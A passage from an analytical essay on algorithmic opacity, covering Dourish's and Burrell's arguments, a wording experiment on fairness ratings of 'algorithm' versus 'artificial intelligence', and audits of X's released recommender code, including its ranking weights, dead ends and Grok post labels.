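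The largest of these figures are less impressive than they look. People rated "computer" as by far the most tangible, but people can touch a computer. To that extent, the experiment measured what the words mean rather than how wording changes people's view of the same thing.

The participants also judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term used for the system made no significant difference to these judgments. Langer and colleagues suggest that the explicit comparison with a human may have led people to treat every term as simply "not a human".

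The second experiment, with 622 people, held the situation constant. It used short stories that Min Kyung Lee wrote for a 2018 study about decisions affecting an employee, here called Chris. In one, the decision-maker assigns him a machine part to check in a factory; in the other, it evaluates his work at a call center from recordings of his calls. Each participant read one story, with either "a manager" or one of six terms for the system as the decision-maker, and rated fairness and trust from 1 to 7. The averages were as follows:

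| Decision-maker | Fairness, evaluation | Trust, evaluation | Fairness, assignment | Trust, assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
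| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

When the system evaluated Chris's work, people rated it fairer if it was called an "algorithm" than if it was called "artificial intelligence". The difference was moderate, about half a standard deviation, between groups of 47 and 40 people. The task mattered much more than the term. Fairness ratings for "artificial intelligence" were 2.6 points higher in assignment than in evaluation, while the widest gap between any two terms was about one point. No term was always the best. "Sophisticated statistical model" earned the most trust of the six terms in evaluation and the least in assignment. Ratings of procedural justice, which combined seven questions such as whether Chris could appeal, did not change significantly with the term.

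Langer and colleagues conclude that the choice of term can determine whether a study replicates. Lee had found no significant difference between people's trust in a manager and in an algorithm to assign work. Their experiment reproduced Lee's result for "computer program" and "robot" but not for the other four terms. One of those four was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so wording cannot fully explain why the results differ.

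The experiment does little to support Dourish's case to critics who write for the public. His distinctions would often lead a careful writer to say "program" where others say "algorithm". In the evaluation story, "computer program" scored lower for fairness than "algorithm", although Langer and colleagues did not test that difference directly. A campaigner trying to stir up opposition would have done best with "artificial intelligence", whether or not the term was accurate. That may have changed, since the study appeared before chatbots made the term an everyday one.

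The experiments also don't test Dourish's prediction about engineers. Langer and colleagues suggest that people trained in computer science might react less to the terms, because they know that some are interchangeable, or more, because they notice the differences, but they leave this to future research. Even that research would concern single words, while Dourish was writing about whole critiques. A closer test would be to show engineers two versions of the same complaint about a hiring system, one blaming "the algorithm" and the other blaming the training data, and see which they took more seriously.

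## Evidence from source code: what publishing an algorithm reveals

Critics often want companies to open their algorithms to outside audits. Dourish doubts that an audit would reveal as much as they hope. His doubts were hard to test in 2016, because few large platforms had published the code that ranks their users' posts. Twitter, now called X, published much of its code in 2023 and has since published a good deal more.

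### Three sources of opacity

Dourish takes his main distinction from an article by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, published in the same journal earlier in 2016. Burrell gives three reasons why an algorithm may be opaque: the company keeps it secret, outsiders lack the skill to read it, or it learned from data and relies on patterns that nobody put into words.

Dourish thinks audits would be most useful against secrecy, because an auditor could see what a company such as Google hides from everyone else. They would help less with the public's lack of technical skill. Few people can read code, so auditing would remain the work of a profession, and Dourish recalls the trouble with financial audits at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditors had approved misleading accounts.

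Dourish considers machine learning the most serious obstacle to auditing an algorithm. A program that learns to read handwriting from thousands of samples contains no description of the letter A, only arrangements of strokes that tend to go with it. Audit therefore "has no power to reveal what the algorithm knows". Similarly, his credit card company can tell that a purchase is odd but not what is odd about it.

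This is true of an auditor who only reads, but auditors can also experiment. Someone investigating the blocked purchase could submit it again with a different amount, then from a different country, and note when the block disappears. In one such audit, which Bekavac and Mayer (2026) recount, Twitter's own researchers found that its ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the left in six of seven countries. They didn't need to know what the model had learned to find this.

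### Occupy Wall Street and the two moves of scale

Dourish takes an example from an essay by Gillespie. In 2011, Occupy Wall Street activists were surprised that their movement never became a trending topic on Twitter. Some suspected censorship, since pop stars' haircuts and tattoos did trend. Twitter's engineers denied censoring anything but could not explain the result. They knew how the procedure weighted the properties of tweets and hashtags, but not enough about the posts themselves, such as how people had picked up the topic and passed it on.

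Suppose, to simplify, that the procedure ranks topics by the percentage growth in their posts over an hour. A movement that goes from 40,000 posts to 44,000 has grown by 10%, while a haircut that goes from 100 to 5,000 has grown fiftyfold. The haircut trends, although nobody at Twitter prefers it. An engineer could easily explain this with the procedure and both sets of counts, but not with the procedure alone.

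Dourish tells the story while discussing machine learning, but the same puzzle can arise with a formula this simple. He adds that the circumstances are hard to recreate because the patterns in the data are short-lived. This difficulty depends partly on record-keeping, since a company can store the counts.

He also describes two changes of scale in Big Data. Analysts go from small to big when they pool individual records to make statistical statements about a population. They go back from big to small when they name a cluster of data points, for example "pregnant women" or "disaffected voters". The software detects only that some things occur together. People supply the name and the explanation, and they tend to find the kinds of categories they expected, such as voters in electoral data and consumers in purchase data. An auditor who examined only the clustering procedure would miss the naming.

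By 2016 some European legislators had shifted their focus from auditing automated systems to letting people learn how those systems had reached decisions about them. Dourish asks how much detail would count as an explanation. He also points out that software would have to generate the explanation, which would then need explaining itself.

### Three tasks for research

One of the three subjects Dourish proposes for research is data structures, the forms that data must take before an algorithm can process it. He thinks debates about privacy have concentrated on how much data companies collect and neglected how they organize it.

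Dourish also discusses identity, or how people come to treat an algorithm as the same one over time. Google changes its systems out of public view, so it is unclear what "Google's search term prediction algorithm" refers to from one year to the next.

Dourish also asks researchers to study how algorithms and data change each other, as in the feedback loop around Twitter's trending topics. By contrast, a procedure for modelling climate data does not alter the climate, but it may influence which sensors scientists design.

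### Burke's search for algorithms in code

In *Occluded algorithms* (2019), also published in *Big Data & Society*, Adam Burke looked for algorithms in modern codebases. He distinguishes two definitions of the term. The "structural programming" definition is close to how computer scientists use the word and, like Wirth's formula, belongs to the tradition of structured programming. The "systemic" definition is looser and comes from ethnographers' observations of how people talk about software at work and in everyday life.

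One of his examples, as inkdroid summarizes it, is Python's function for sorting lists. A programmer can sort a list with one command and never see how the function works. This is convenient, but it makes the programmer rather like a Facebook user who takes the order of the news feed at face value.

The comparison has a limit, because Python's source code is public and Facebook's ranking code is not. Python's sorting function also shows why it is hard to decide whether a changed algorithm is still the same one. In 2022 its developers changed the rule that decides which sorted stretches of a list to merge first. Most programmers probably didn't notice, because the function kept its name and still returns the same lists. Even so, a computer scientist could reasonably call it a new algorithm.

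Burke argues that the separation of algorithms from social concerns mirrors the separation of algorithms from data structures. He thinks separating algorithms from social concerns makes code clearer and more transparent, and he rejects the idea that engineers do it to guard a professional boundary or evade responsibility. His view is plausible for a sorting function, which one can check without knowing what the list is for. It is harder to apply to a recommender, whose program contains judgments about what people should see.

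### The audit of X's recommender

When Twitter released its code in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, said that anyone interested would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what the site would probably show to users. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the release highly redacted and incomplete, though he saw no sign that the code was inauthentic.

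Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen, published a much fuller examination of the same repository in November 2026. They studied it after a large update in September 2025, when it held about 615,000 lines of code, mostly in Scala and Java, for dozens of services. Such work is rare. In a review they cite of 176 algorithm audits, only one had inspected source code, and it did not concern a recommender.

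Reading all of this from start to finish would have been impractical, and the settings that matter most would still have been missing. Bekavac and Mayer instead worked backwards from the "For You" timeline that users see. They listed the components that X had publicly described as live or new, found where the timeline code used them, and followed each one back to whatever produced its data. They set aside any component that the live pipeline never reached. Each trail ended either inside the repository or at a dead end, where running code depended on something X had not published. They sorted the components into four tiers:

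| Tier | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The weights that turn predictions into a score |
| III. Interface only | A call to something outside the release | The ranking model |
| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into people's feeds |

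To show how the tiers combine, they traced how a verified user's reply is scored for someone who does not follow that user. A model not included in the released code predicts 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the viewer will like the reply. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. It then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the original score.

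But X can override both factors when the system runs, and the released code sets all 30 ranking weights to zero. As released, the code would give every post a base score of zero. It lists the reactions X can reward, but readers can't tell from it which of them X actually rewards.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends: three in tier II, six in tier III and four in tier IV. They conclude that the components that filter and rank posts fall into the two least inspectable tiers. However, their table puts the ranking weights in tier II, which is more inspectable.

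They also found 36 references to parameters that the 2025 code does not define. All of these references were in old code that the live pipeline no longer reached, and X had defined every parameter in a version from July 2023. The parameters included settings for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A critic who searched the 2025 code for that word could have accused X of hiding the details of a filter that the released timeline no longer used.

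The history of paid verification can mislead readers in a similar way. The March 2023 code multiplied the scores of verified authors by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 timeline no longer has those boosts, but verification is still an input to the ranking model, where it could raise or lower a post's score by an unknown amount.

### What Grok changed

The 2025 update added Grok, X's large language model. When X turns this feature on, the system attaches 13 annotations to each post, including whether Grok classifies the post as spam, how far it counts as "slop", and its political leaning. The filters that use these annotations are easy to read because they just remove posts that Grok has flagged. However, the release does not include the model, its instructions or any definition of spam or slop. X disclosed more about its 2023 abuse classifier, publishing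 the training code and the eight labels, though not the trained model or its data.

Bekavac and Mayer argue that even publishing Grok and its instructions would not make the labels reproducible, because a language model may label the same post differently on a second run. But X stores one set of annotations for each post, so an auditor with access to them could check which label led to a decision, though not why Grok produced it.

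Grok also complicates Dourish's account of the move from big to small, in which people name what the software has found. Somebody at X presumably chose the list of labels, but Grok determines which posts count as "slop". Another part of X's system groups some 20 million accounts into about 145,000 unnamed communities. The release contains no explanation of what any of them means, but the program can still use them to find and rank posts.

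The political label shows why Dourish wanted more attention to data structures. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. But a critic concerned only with the ranking algorithm could miss that once a post's record has a field for left, right or neutral, other programs can use it. The released code can already log how many posts of each kind a particular viewer received, although this logging is off by default.

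### Secrecy and the other obstacles

Bekavac and Mayer cite neither Dourish nor Burrell, but their findings bear on both. The findings support Dourish's claim that algorithms are scattered through programs. The code that scores one reply depends on the timeline service, a user database, an external model and a second service that gathers posts from about 35 sources. This scattering made the algorithm laborious to recover, but one can still state it as a weighted sum with a few adjustments. It did not "dissolve into nothing" under inspection, as Dourish thought it might.

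There is less evidence on platform effects. The audit shows that much of X's behavior depends on settings and services outside the code. But Dourish was mainly concerned with how one algorithm varies between languages and machines, and the audit covered only one version of the live system. X later published a rewritten system, more than a third of it in Rust, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*. The rewrite also changed the ranking method, so comparing the two systems could not isolate the effect of the platform.

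The audit is consistent with Dourish's claim about dependence on data, although it could not test that claim. An auditor can predict from the code that a three-day-old post will not reach the main ranking, but would also need the trained model and the viewer's history to predict which of two new posts will come first.

Most of the 13 dead ends result from ordinary secrecy. X could publish its ranking weights, disclose whether it has switched on Grok's filters and explain how it selects evergreen posts. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that trade secrets and the risk of manipulation may justify some omissions. They offer their inventory as a list of questions for researchers who request data under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The opacity of machine learning would become the main obstacle only if X released its trained models and outsiders still could not tell why a post scored well.

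Lack of skill may be less of an obstacle to reading source code than it was in 2016. Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and trace references across files, then verified every claim about the code themselves. This let two researchers work through a codebase that would once have needed a larger team, though they still had to know what to check.

### The releases of 2026

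X published the rewritten recommender in January 2026, in a separate repository that Bekavac and Mayer did not analyze. Its documentation, as quoted in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, says that X removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A model based on Grok now uses a user's earlier likes, replies and shares to predict how that user will react to each post. The code therefore contains fewer rules to read, and Burrell's point about machine learning applies more strongly because more of the decision depends on a trained model.

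In May, X added a program that runs the process from end to end (xAI, *X For You Feed Algorithm*, 2026), but the ranking weights were still missing, according to the blog nisalrenuja. X published them on August 13, along with code for its filters, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), whose title translates as "Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like". For the new system, this filled one of the most important gaps that Bekavac and Mayer had found in the old one, and showed that X had chosen to leave it.

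*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, describes roughly sixty predictions, each multiplied by its own ranking weight. These weights are different from the learned numbers inside the model that makes the predictions, which engineers also call weights. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report in which an X executive said outsiders could run the ranker themselves. But *What's missing*, an anonymous guide, lists the live model's learned numbers and the instructions for X's labelling system among the things X has not released. If that is right, outsiders can reproduce how X combines the predictions but not the predictions themselves.

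Publication also doesn't prove that X runs the code it publishes, as several commenters on Slashdot objected. In July Musk promised to open the entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Even an accurate release soon goes out of date, because platforms often change their ranking weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted about the 2023 code.

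The releases since August make such changes visible. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each release with Claude, recorded the weight for the prediction that a viewer will mark a post "not interested". It went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two changes increased the weight's magnitude by exactly 10 percent and the last by 5 percent, which suggests that someone at X chose them and that training did not produce them.

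The weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty, measured in likes, fell from about 86 to 79. The algorithm has stayed the same in the technical sense, because the program still multiplies and adds, but it has changed several times for someone whose posts have lost readers. Only a dated series of releases can show when those changes happened.

The same thread contains an example of algorithms and data changing each other. In November X introduced labels for posts that press people to reply, share or click, and X says its ranking ignores predicted replies to posts with the reply label. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force, because the last switch that controls it was not in the public code, but he warns his readers that fishing for replies may no longer work. If they stop, the posts that X's system has to rank will change.
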